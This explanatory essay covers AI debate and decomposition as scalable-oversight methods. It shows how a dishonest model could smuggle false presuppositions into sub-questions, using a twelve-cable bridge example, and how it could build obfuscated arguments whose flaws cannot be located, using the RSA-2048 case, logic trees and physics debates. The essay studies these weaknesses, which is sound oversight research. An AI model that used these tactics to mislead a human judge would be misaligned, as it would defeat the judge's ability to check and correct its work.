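# False assumptions hidden in the sub-questions of AI debate, and the obfuscated arguments problem

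## How debate and decomposition rely on checking small questions

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may know much less than either debater, decides who argued better. The winner earns a reward in training, and the hope is that honest argument is the best way to win. In a closely related method, decomposition, someone breaks a hard question into easier sub-questions and uses their answers to answer the hard one. Researchers classify both as approaches to "scalable oversight", the problem of how people can keep giving accurate feedback to AI systems that become more capable than they are.

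Both methods are attractive because a person has to check only a small piece of a large argument. But the model being examined may be the one writing the small questions.

### Work that people cannot check directly

Developers often train language models on human ratings, where a person compares two outputs and picks the better one. This works as long as the person can tell which is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the debate method, distinguishes three kinds of task. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. In the third kind, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to see, so even a confident approval is weak evidence that the answer is right. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives two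 examples of tasks that are too hard to judge: setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can take in enough of the information to say whether a decision was good, and waiting years for the results would make training too slow.

A long document can be hard to check even when every sentence is easy to read. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that a misplaced comma in a law or contract has cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right. Yet paying experts to read an entire contract to produce one training label is far too expensive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York State laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for those laws did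 not realise how much power they were giving him.

Research has the same problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that carries out a whole quantitative social science project. The finished paper might look sound even if the agent calculated hundreds of subgroup statistics and then wrote up the most surprising one.

Software development already has a shortage of human attention. By the end of the 28 months that *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers, AI tools were writing most of the participating developers' code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at one large company, describes human review as the bottleneck. People who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up. This correlation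 from a single company is weak evidence about what AI reviewers could do under better rules, but it suggests that adding a second model does not automatically solve the problem.

### Debate: following one line of argument

In the simplest version of the game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a claim to test in each setting and don't assume it holds everywhere.

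"AI safety via debate" first illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one branch, so nobody lists the beaches, the weather or the other islands. If both debaters are strong, each has steered towards the branch that most weakens the opponent's case, so the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

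A second example, from arithmetic, shows the mechanism clearly. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to some large number *x*, and Bob thinks she is lying. Alice must also state how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, and subtracting that from her total gives her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts is false too. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. For a range of about a million numbers, this takes twenty splits. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way and then checks whether that one number is prime.

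A debater who lies about the total here must also lie about at least one of the two halves, because the halves always cover the whole range and the judge can see that they add up to the claimed total. Arguments in ordinary language come with no such guarantee, which causes much of the difficulty with sub-questions.

Debates about practical matters are supposed to narrow in a similar way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debater that has written a large change to a program and an opponent that reviews it. The opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a software library. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person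 can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the program.

*Writeup* describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people debate tricky physics problems before human judges. Free-form debates went badly because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer the conversation away from weak spots. The team moved to a stricter format, in which each side makes an argument of two to four claims within 250 characters and may object to the other's argument. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the judge's verdict on the final round decides the whole debate. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

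### Decomposition: a tree of sub-questions

The best-known version of decomposition in AI training is iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues introduced. A person with a question too hard to answer alone asks copies of the current model one sub-question at a time, until she can answer the original. The developers then train the model to produce that answer directly, without the sub-questions. Each round of training improves the model's sub-answers, so the person can take on harder questions in the next round.

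At first, the person is the decomposer, who breaks the claim into parts. To save her time, the developers soon train a second model to imitate how she picks sub-questions and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues also expect that people might delegate finding useful sub-questions to the main model once it is very capable. The original plan therefore allows for a model to write the questions used to examine it.

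Their experiments don't show how well this works on real questions. They used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. They acknowledge that such tests provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

Ought, a research organisation, studied the human side of decomposition under the name "factored cognition". Its *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can hand tasks to 100 fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If each copy also has 100 copies of its own, the second layer alone contains 10,000 helpers, and hardly any of them know the original question. Ought asked how much difficult thinking could be done through small contributions from people who do not know the big picture.

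Ought (2020) also tried a version with real participants. An expert read a film review and wrote a true or false claim about it, with supporting sub-claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that cut against the argument. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if all its steps passed. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments, and the largest arguments had about four steps on average. The procedure caught some false claims, but different judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the success rate depended heavily on how Ought pooled their estimates.

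### What the judge sees

At the end of either process, the judge has to answer one narrow question, such as whether a number is prime or which version of a library is running, with little else to consider. In Ought's experiment, the judge of a single sub-claim saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotation and up to 200 of rebuttal. OpenAI's judges could read earlier rounds, but mainly to work out what the words in the last round meant.

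Irving and colleagues worried about this from the beginning. They imagined a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can follow only three at a time. In theory, this limit matters surprisingly little, since an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the score. They were less sure about human judges and ordinary arguments, and asked whether a debater could "sneak in a statement that appears logical but contains a hidden flaw".

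Mathematical work on debate sets such worries aside by replacing the judge with a human oracle. This is a function that takes a question, written as a string of *l* bits, and returns one bit, 1 for yes or 0 for no:

O: {0,1}^*l* → {0,1}

The oracle stands for human judgment, and in these models its answers define what is correct. Debaters may consult it freely, because a well-trained model can predict what a person would say. Only the questions that go to an actual person are counted. In the simplest protocol, the first debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the second points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step with at most one question to the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 that a fixed number of human judgments is enough for a broad class of problems, however long the reasoning is. For a contract, a human rater would see the same handful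 of sentences whether it had ten pages or a thousand.

### Choosing which questions to check

There are two reasons to check only some of the sub-questions. First, a large claim may break into thousands of them, and answering them all could take longer than examining the claim directly. Second, if an opposing model can locate the flaw and is rewarded for exposing it, the judge can skip the rest of the argument.

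These two reasons lead to different ways of choosing. With no opponent, the natural choice is a spot-check, in which the judge examines a random sample of the sub-questions. Ought hoped that people with no knowledge of a field would one day be able to spot-check experts' arguments in this way. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what a sample can guarantee, using a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, *J* of them in all: each speaker and room must be available, and no two overlapping sessions may share either. She draws one at random and compares it with the records. If the schedule contains a conflict, a correctly executed check finds it with probability of at least 1/*J*, and *m* independent checks all miss it with probability of at most

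(1 − 1/*J*)^*m*

The bound is weak when faults are rare. If one requirement in a list of 1,000 fails, a hundred random checks will miss it about nine times in ten. If fifty fail, a hundred random checks will miss all of them less than one time in a hundred.

Zhang and colleagues say the guarantee holds only if the sample comes from the complete list and the checks run against fixed records. In their example, the organiser writes the list herself before the model says anything, so its answers cannot change what she checks. When a model writes the decomposition, neither part of this arrangement holds by default. Random sampling can only select questions that are on the list, and even a list of a thousand questions can still omit an important one.

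When an opponent chooses which step to check, one fault among a million steps is no harder to expose than one among ten, provided that the opponent knows where it is. This advantage disappears if the opponent doesn't know, as in the obfuscated arguments problem, where neither debater can find the faulty step in an argument that both know is wrong.

Some later protocols with proofs combine the two approaches and have the opponent draw at random. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers (two-thirds minus a half). Bob draws one paper at random from her two-thirds, and the chance that she misreported it is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four, however many papers there are. Random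 sampling works well here because Alice must misreport many papers to defend a false majority, but it is much less likely to catch the error in a claim that fails on a single point.

### A bridge with twelve cables

An invented case makes this concrete. A model claims that all twelve cables of a bridge are within safety limits. Inspectors have in fact examined only eight, and all eight were fine. An honest decomposer might break the claim into five sub-questions:

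1. Does the bridge have twelve cables?
2. Were all twelve cables inspected?
3. Does every reading in the inspection log fall within the stated limit?
4. Is the stated limit the one in the bridge's design documents?
5. Did the inspectors' gauge pass its last calibration?

The claim is supported only if all five answers are yes. The second answer is no, so the claim is unsupported. It may still be true, since nobody has checked the other four cables and they could be in perfect condition.

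A judge who checks one of the five questions at random has a one in five chance of finding the problem, and a judge who checks three different ones has a three in five chance. An opponent who has read the log does better by pointing the judge directly to the second question, and the judge then opens the log and counts eight entries. The other four questions don't reveal the gap, so a judge who checked only those would answer every one correctly and still accept the claim.

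Now suppose the model never asks whether anyone inspected all twelve cables, but words every other question as if someone had. Linguists call this kind of built-in assumption a presupposition. Can a judge who checks a few of the other questions still find out that nobody inspected four of the cables?

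## What a question takes for granted

Suppose an inspector asks, "Has cable 5 stopped vibrating?" A colleague who answers either yes or no accepts that the cable used to vibrate. The earlier vibration is a presupposition of the question, which means the question takes it for granted. *Presupposition* (Rumfitt, 1998) gives the example "Fred knows that the earth moves". Whether you affirm or deny this statement, you accept that the earth moves.

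### Finding the presupposition

The usual way to find a presupposition is to change the sentence and see what survives. Take "The inspection of all the cables found rust." You can infer from it that someone inspected all the cables, and also that there is rust. Now turn the sentence into a denial, a question, a condition and a guess:

- The inspection of all the cables did not find rust.
- Did the inspection of all the cables find rust?
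- If the inspection of all the cables found rust, the bridge will close.
- Perhaps the inspection of all the cables found rust.

None of these implies that there is rust, but they all suggest that someone inspected all the cables. Linguists call this survival "projection", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes it as the hallmark of presupposition. The entry recommends testing a sentence with several changes, because a single one can mislead. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that she hasn't.

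Certain words and constructions, known as triggers, regularly bring a presupposition with them. Here is one bridge question for each of six common triggers.

| Trigger | Question | What the question takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description ("the ...") | Did the repair to cable 4 hold? | Someone repaired cable 4 |
| "Again" | Did cable 6 fail its test again? | Cable 6 had failed before |
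| "Stop" | Has cable 5 stopped vibrating? | Cable 5 used to vibrate |
| "Realise" | Did the engineer realise that cable 2 was loose? | Cable 2 was loose |
| Why-question | Why did cable 8 pass? | Cable 8 passed |
| Opening clause | After the crew tightened cable 1, did its tension hold steady? | The crew tightened cable 1 |

You can't answer a why-question with yes or no, but any direct answer grants the presupposition in the same way.

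Triggers are not completely reliable. "The engineer doesn't know that cable 2 is loose" normally takes it for granted that the cable is loose. But an engineer who says "I don't know that cable 2 is loose" is expressing doubt. Searching a question for a fixed list of words will therefore produce some false alarms.

### What is not a presupposition

An ordinary logical consequence of a sentence, or entailment, no longer follows when the sentence is denied. "The inspectors examined all twelve cables" entails that they examined cable 9, but "The inspectors did not examine all twelve cables" does not settle whether they examined cable 9. An honest decomposer can therefore safely ask, "Did the inspectors examine all twelve cables?", because the question asks about coverage directly and a judge can reject the claim by answering no.

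An implicature is a hint that hearers take from a speaker's choice of words. "Most of the cables passed" suggests that some did not, but the speaker can withdraw the suggestion by adding "in fact, all of them did". A speaker cannot withdraw a presupposition this way, because "The inspection of all the cables found rust, but nobody inspected all the cables" is a contradiction. A presupposition is easier to reject when it is inside a question. Someone who is asked "Did the inspection of all the cables find rust?" could answer "No, there was no such inspection", but only if they are able to say more than "no".

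A false presupposition differs from an ambiguity because it can remain after every word in the question is clear. If the bridge has a legal limit and a stricter design limit, "Is cable 3 within the limit?" is ambiguous because it could be about either. Dishonest debaters can exploit such double meanings too, but the judge can clear one up by asking which limit the speaker means.

A decomposer can also state an assumption openly, as in "Supposing that the inspectors examined all the cables, is every cable within the limit?" This wording makes it clear that the assumption isn't settled, and a "yes" supports only a conditional conclusion. Similarly, "If there was an inspection of all the cables, the inspection of all the cables found rust" contains the same definite description as before, but the sentence as a whole doesn't take the inspection for granted, because the "if" clause introduces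 it first.

This problem most closely resembles the fallacy of the complex question. "Have the inspectors stopped skipping cables?" assumes that they used to skip them. If nobody has shown that they did, it is a fallacy to demand a yes or no and then treat the answer as an admission. The same question is fair once the inspectors have admitted skipping cables, so a presupposition is not a fallacy in itself. Textbooks also use the name for two questions combined into one, such as "Did the inspectors examine every cable and find no rust?" That kind is less likely to trap a judge, who can say no if either half is false.

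*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) tests language models on direct and loaded questions about German politics. A direct question has the form "Is it true that ...?", and the right answer is yes or no. A loaded question presupposes something false, as in "Did the voters find out that ...?" followed by a position that a party does not hold. The study treats the correct reply to a loaded question as something like "wait a minute" followed by a correction, rather than yes or no.

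### How an unstated assumption becomes shared

People in a conversation rely on information that they treat as shared, which philosophers call the common ground. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) says a claim belongs to it if everyone in the group accepts the claim for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting is weaker than believing, since you can accept something for the sake of argument while thinking it false. Stalnaker treats presupposing as primarily something that speakers do, rather than sentences, and a speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common ground.

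Speakers often presuppose things their hearers don't know. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but he can tell from her words that she is treating this as shared information. He assumes she knows whether she has a sister, so he believes it too. It becomes common ground without Alice asserting it or Bob asking about it.

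In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis calls this silent acceptance accommodation. His rule is that if someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four balls. If he walks after three, the score does not change to make him right, whereas the score of a conversation often does change in this way, "provided that nobody objects". Lewis also mentions debaters, each of whom tries to get the other to join him in presupposing parts of his case.

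Taking a claim for granted changes only whether people treat it as true. If everyone at a meeting starts talking about "the inspection of all the cables", the full inspection becomes common ground, but four of the cables are still unexamined. Bob's reasoning was sound because Alice was honest and knew her own family. A judge in a debate can't assume that a debater is honest, because that is part of what the debate is supposed to test.

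The Stanford article says accommodation works only if the new information is not contentious or otherwise remarkable. In an example Stalnaker borrows from the linguist Kai von Fintel, a daughter tells her father, who doesn't know she is engaged, that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle. He is unlikely to accept the engagement without comment. A complete inspection of a bridge is much less surprising, so the theory gives a reason to think a judge might accept one without comment, though only experiments can show how often real judges do.

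### Presuppositions that need an answer

A decomposer can't avoid presuppositions and shouldn't try to, because later questions have to build on earlier answers. The second question in the honest list for the bridge was whether the inspectors had examined all twelve cables. That question presupposes that the bridge has twelve cables, which the first question settles. If a judge counted only ten, the second question would need rewriting before anyone answered it.

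Linguists have a similar requirement. The Stanford article describes Lauri Karttunen's 1974 proposal that a presupposition must follow from the context at the point where its trigger occurs. That context includes anything earlier sentences have added. "Fred left. Mary knows that Fred left" sounds normal, but the two sentences sound odd in the reverse order. Karttunen calls a presupposition that meets the requirement "satisfied". Since accommodation can also add to the context, a presupposition can be satisfied even if nobody has offered any evidence for it.

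An argument has to meet a stricter standard. Natural deduction, a common way of writing logical proofs, lets you assume anything you like in the middle of a proof, but you have to keep track of what you assumed. Let A be "the inspectors examined every cable" and B be "every cable is within the limit". Let Γ stand for everything you have already established, including that every cable the inspectors examined was within the limit. From Γ and A together you can prove B. You may then discharge A, which means turning it into a condition of the conclusion:

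if Γ, A ⊢ B, then Γ ⊢ A → B

The symbol ⊢ means "proves" and the arrow means "if ... then". The proof no longer assumes A, but it shows only that if the inspectors examined every cable, then every cable is within the limit. To prove B by itself, you have to prove A separately rather than assume it.

The usual way to discharge a presupposition in a decomposition is to include a sub-question that establishes it. A presupposition is undischarged if no other listed sub-question establishes it. Another question with the same presupposition does not establish it. For example, a "yes" to "Did the inspection of all the cables follow the manual?" is no evidence that anyone inspected all the cables, because the question already takes that for granted.

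Some undischarged presuppositions do little harm. The honest list presupposes that an inspection log exists and includes no question about whether it does, but a judge who tries to open the log will soon find out if it is missing. Leaving a presupposition undischarged is a serious fault when the conclusion depends on it, because the argument then lacks a premise. The argument still lacks that premise if the presupposition happens to be true, though its conclusion may be correct.

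### Forty questions about eight cables

Now suppose that a dishonest decomposer writes the questions for the bridge. The log contains five measurements for each of the eight cables that the inspectors examined: tension, diameter, depth of rust, number of broken wires and movement at the anchor. The decomposer turns each measurement into a sub-question, which makes forty. One of them is:

*In the inspection of all the bridge's cables, was the tension of cable 3 within the stated limit?*

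The other thirty-nine questions open with the same words and differ only in the cable and the measurement. None of them is about how many cables the bridge has or how many the inspectors examined. The opening words pass the tests for a presupposition. For example, someone who says "In the inspection of all the bridge's cables, the tension of cable 3 was not within the stated limit" still takes for granted that all the cables were inspected.

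A judge who receives the question about cable 3 looks up the tension in the log, sees that it is within the limit, and answers yes. Nobody has forged a reading, and "yes" is the right answer about all forty measurements. The decomposer then concludes that all twelve cables are within safety limits.

That conclusion needs two premises:

1. The inspectors examined every cable.
2. Every cable they examined was within the limit on every measurement.

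The forty answers establish the second premise, but the first is false. It appears only in the opening words, which no judge has to check. Twelve cables with five measurements each would give sixty readings. The log has forty, enough for eight cables, so the argument provides no evidence about the other four.

Replacing the opening with "In the inspection that the log records" would leave all forty answers unchanged, but they would no longer seem to cover the whole bridge. The original opening therefore doesn't affect the measurements and matters only because it supplies the missing premise.

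This is presupposition smuggling, in which the decomposer gets a false claim accepted by writing sub-questions that assume it instead of asking about it. The false claim here is a shared presupposition because all forty questions assume it. Restoring the second question from the honest list would expose it. Someone with the whole list might also notice that it mentions only eight cables, but a judge who sees only one question, about cable 3, could not.

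### Yes, no or neither

"Yes" is not obviously the correct answer to a question about an inspection that never took place. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about a similar case, the sentence "The king of France is bald", spoken when France has no king.

Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that the sentence is false. On his analysis it means that there is exactly one king of France and he is bald:

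∃x (K(x) ∧ ∀y (K(y) → y = x) ∧ B(x))

Here K means "is a king of France" and B means "is bald", so the statement is that some x is a king of France, nothing else is, and x is bald. It is false because France has no king. On the same analysis, the correct answer to the question about the bridge's cable 3 is "no", because there was no inspection of all the cables in which its tension could have been within the limit.

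In *On Referring* (1950), Strawson rejected this analysis. Someone who calls the king of France bald presupposes that there is a king but does not assert it, and if there is no king, the statement is neither true nor false. This idea leads to a standard definition, under which sentence A presupposes sentence B if B is true whenever A is true or false. On this view, the question about cable 3 has no correct yes-or-no answer.

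Strawson's theory allows a meaningful sentence to be neither true nor false. Cohen (2008), in *Strawson*, considers this the theory's main weakness, since Strawson has to explain why it can happen. Russell replied that Strawson had relied on "present" in "the present King of France", a word whose reference depends on when someone says it. Russell said that if he had written "in 1905" instead, Strawson's argument would have collapsed.

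Strawson later partly changed his mind. By 1964 he thought it natural to say that "Jones spent the morning at the local swimming pool" is simply false if there is no local pool. The sentence is about Jones and how he spent his morning, so we can still judge it without a pool. For other triggers, a false presupposition seems to leave the sentence true. The Stanford article's example is "Carnap managed to be born on May 18, 1891". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap was born that day, but the sentence wrongly presupposes that this took some effort on his part.

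A judge also has some reason to answer "yes" about cable 3. Stalnaker describes a party where Alice says that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. The man she means is actually drinking Perrier from a cocktail glass. Bob knows this, but he also knows which man she means, so he could tell her whether that man is a philosopher. Similarly, a judge who reads about "the inspection of all the bridge's cables" can work out that the decomposer means the inspection in the log, and report that cable 3 passed. This seems the most natural reading of the question, because the judge has a log to check and a number to compare.

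In ordinary conversation, people rarely have to choose between these views. They can say that cable 3's tension was fine and that nobody examined four of the other cables. A judge who may only say yes or no can't report both facts. The human oracle in the mathematical work on debate has the same limit, since it returns a single bit for every question.

If the judge says yes, the record of the measurement is accurate but the false premise goes unchallenged. If the judge says no, following Russell's analysis, the argument stops, but readers will probably think that cable 3 failed. That analysis would also require a "no" if the question had been whether the tension was *outside* the limit, so the answer gives no information about the cable. On Strawson's original view, both answers are wrong. A scheme that restricts judges to yes or no therefore needs a rule for questions with false presuppositions,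 which a judge can apply only after noticing that the presupposition is false.

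## The obfuscated arguments problem

In the earlier debate about prime numbers, Bob wins because he can tell which half of the range has a false count. Suppose instead that the range is too large for either debater to count. They can count short blocks exactly but can only roughly estimate longer ones. Both happen to know the true total, and Alice announces a total that is eight too high.

To defend it, Alice estimates the count for each half and finds that her estimates add up to about eight less than she needs. She adds four to each. Bob knows that her total is wrong, but an error of four is too small for his own estimates to reveal, so he picks a half at random. Alice keeps splitting the piece Bob picks in the same way, and the error in each piece shrinks to about two, then to about one. After that, most of the pieces contain no error. If the range consists of a million short blocks, about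 eight have a false count, and Bob will almost certainly end up at a block where Alice is right.

Barnes and colleagues described the general form of this example after seeing the same difficulty in one of their physics debates at OpenAI. The question was which of two pipes would squirt water further. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was confident that without friction the water from both had to go equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water further. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say which step had failed.

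### What makes an argument obfuscated

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem. By then their team had fixed several other weaknesses with new rules, such as cross-examination and a "meta-debate" about whether the sub-answers support the conclusion, but none of these rules solved this one. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and three other things are true:

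- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to reach a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A judge can't reject every long argument that the opponent distrusts, because some honest arguments are also long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument has a flaw somewhere that nobody can find. An honest argument and an obfuscated one then look almost the same to the judge, since each is complicated and trusted by only one debater. The judge can rarely tell them apart by checking a step, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one.

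The honest debater might be able to defend an argument under attack by telling the judge, "If there were a flaw, my opponent would have found it by now." Barnes and Christiano therefore add a further condition for the problem to arise: she can't convince the judge of this. She might be unable to because the claim is false, because she doesn't know whether it is true, or because she knows it from experience with many similar problems but has no argument that the judge could follow.

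### A number with hidden factors

In the first illustration, the debaters argue about whether RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes, has any prime factors other than itself. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors.

The honest debater applies one of these tests, which shows that the number is composite (not prime). She supports it with a proof in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and replies:

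1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than *X*.

If both statements were true, the number would have no factors (leaving aside *X* itself). The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but the dishonest debater has chosen *X* so that neither seems more likely to be false. The first split would still give the honest debater some help, because the smaller of two prime factors can't exceed the square root of their product. But the difficulty returns when the dishonest debater divides the remaining range again. If the honest debater could always tell which part contained the smaller factor, each answer would halve the range, and about a thousand answers would be enough to factor RSA-2048, which neither debater can do.

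*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* restates this with many intervals. The dishonest debater splits the numbers below RSA-2048 into a long list of intervals and claims that each one contains no prime factor of RSA-2048. At most two of these claims are false. The list is easy to write, but the opponent can do no better than search the intervals one by one.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its two steps must be wrong but he can't tell which. Even so, Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. A capable opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it has none, but failure to find a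 factor in some interval is very weak evidence that there isn't one. The example therefore doesn't meet their further condition. Barnes also said in an interview with Filan (2021) that the proof would be short enough for a mistake to be fairly easy to find.

### One false leaf among a thousand

The appendix to the 2020 post contains an example from formal logic in which the false step is equally likely to be anywhere. A dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F. He chooses an unrelated claim A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts:

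(1) A

(2) A → F

The assertions "A" and "if A, then F" together imply F. Since F is false, "if A, then F" is true exactly when A is false. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and an opponent who knows nothing about A can't tell which.

He then defends each assertion in a similar way, using two more claims, B and C, that are also 50% likely to be true:

(1.1) B → A

(1.2) (B → A) → A

(2.1) C → (A → F)

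(2.2) (C → (A → F)) → (A → F)

The first pair implies (1) and the second pair implies (2), so every step from these four claims up to F is valid. The only fault is in one of the four "leaves", the claims at the bottom of the tree that he hasn't split further. Which leaf is false depends on the truth of A and of one other claim:

| A | Other claim that matters | False leaf |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | (2.1) |
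| True | C is false | (2.2) |
| False | B is true | (1.1) |
| False | B is false | (1.2) |

Each row has a probability of one in four if A, B and C are independent.

The debater can continue for as long as he likes. To defend any claim X, he picks a new claim Y and asserts both Y → X and (Y → X) → X. If X is true, both assertions are true, because "if ... then" statements with a true second part are always true in this logic. If X is false, Y → X is true only when Y is false, and (Y → X) → X is true only when Y is true, so exactly one of them fails. A true claim therefore has two true branches, while a false claim has one true branch and one false branch. The tree begins with a single false claim, so each level contains exactly one. After *d* levels of splitting there are 2^*d* leaves, and the chance that a randomly chosen leaf is the false one is

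1/2^*d*

Ten levels give 1,024 leaves. A judge who checks ten different leaves at random will find the false one with probability 10/1,024, or slightly less than 1%. The judge would need to check 512 leaves to have an even chance of finding it. An opponent who picks a branch at random at each split does no better, since she has to guess correctly ten times in a row.

If F and A had both been true, the same procedure would have produced 1,024 true leaves. The honest debater can say that each leaf has a 99.9% chance of being true, while the dishonest debater says 100%. A judge who examines a single leaf probably can't tell which debater is right about F.

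### The physics debates

Ordinary arguments don't split this neatly, so it matters whether people can do something similar in a debate about the real world. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that an honest debater's best strategy could require an impossible amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano say their new contribution was observing the problem in human debates in ordinary language.

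The questions included ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. For each, the researchers published a tree of sub-questions that defends a wrong answer. In one tree, answering "yes" to the first two sub-questions is supposed to imply that something speeds up, and each "yes" rests on further sub-questions. A tree can fail because one of its dishonest answers is clearly worse than the honest alternative, or because a set of sub-answers doesn't imply the answer above it. The researchers saw no easy way to find the fault without looking at every part of the tree. At the early splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

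The method for constructing these arguments is a looser version of the logic example. The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. He argues for the sub-claim and that it implies his answer. If the answer is wrong, the fault is about equally likely to be in either part, so the opponent gets no hint about where to look. The sub-claim also needs to be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps support the answer. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that his conclusion follows easily.

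Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might distinguish these trees from honest ones, but honest trees can have both. First, the arguments may not match the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. An honest expert may have used shortcuts based on experience, which she can't include in a debate unless she can justify them to the judge, so she may have to write out a longer argument that looks nothing like her own thinking. Second, both kinds of tree turned out to be long, and one mistake can ruin either kind.

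They published two partial honest trees for comparison. One had around 30 nodes (questions or answers) with less than half of the tree written out. The other had more than 20 nodes, but only one branch had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node of the second tree, and would have had to restructure that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg.

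The honest tree with around 30 nodes also shows that debaters may disagree very little by the time they reach a leaf. Under the team's rules, debaters could give probabilities, and a scoring rule rewarded the more accurate ones. At the leaf where the debaters disagreed most, their probabilities were about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater, judges would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

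An example shows why the judge must be so confident. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic score, each debater is rewarded according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the claim is true, the honest debater scores only slightly more than her opponent, because 99.9% is only slightly higher than 96%. If it is false, she scores much less, because she gave that outcome a 0.1% chance and he gave it 4%. Her expected score is higher than his only if the claim's probability is above about 98.9%. A careful judge who is 97% sure the claim is true would therefore still favour her opponent.

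These debates were exploratory, not a controlled trial. When a commenter on the post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the trees, the answer was "not systematically". Barnes told Filan that the team "haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". They had made up and looked over a number of such arguments, and concluded that someone who practised could become good at making them. Barnes was pessimistic herself, but she didn't think this should necessarily convince other people.

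Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it more strongly, saying that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and that debates probably drift towards it in some settings. That description fits the debate about the pipes better than the published trees, which the researchers built on purpose. The examples show that people can write arguments whose flaws look hard to find, but not how often a trained model would produce such arguments or how often a skilled opponent would fail to find the flaws.

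### Small or robust arguments

When the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is, she can only choose branches at random. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can then be trusted if the argument is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

Suppose a tree has 1,024 leaves, but its conclusion can be false only if at least 256 of them are false. If the conclusion is false, a single random check has at least a one in four chance of finding a false leaf, and the chance that ten independent checks all miss is at most (3/4)^10, or about 6%. Ten checks would nearly always miss the single false leaf in the logic example, although that tree is the same size.

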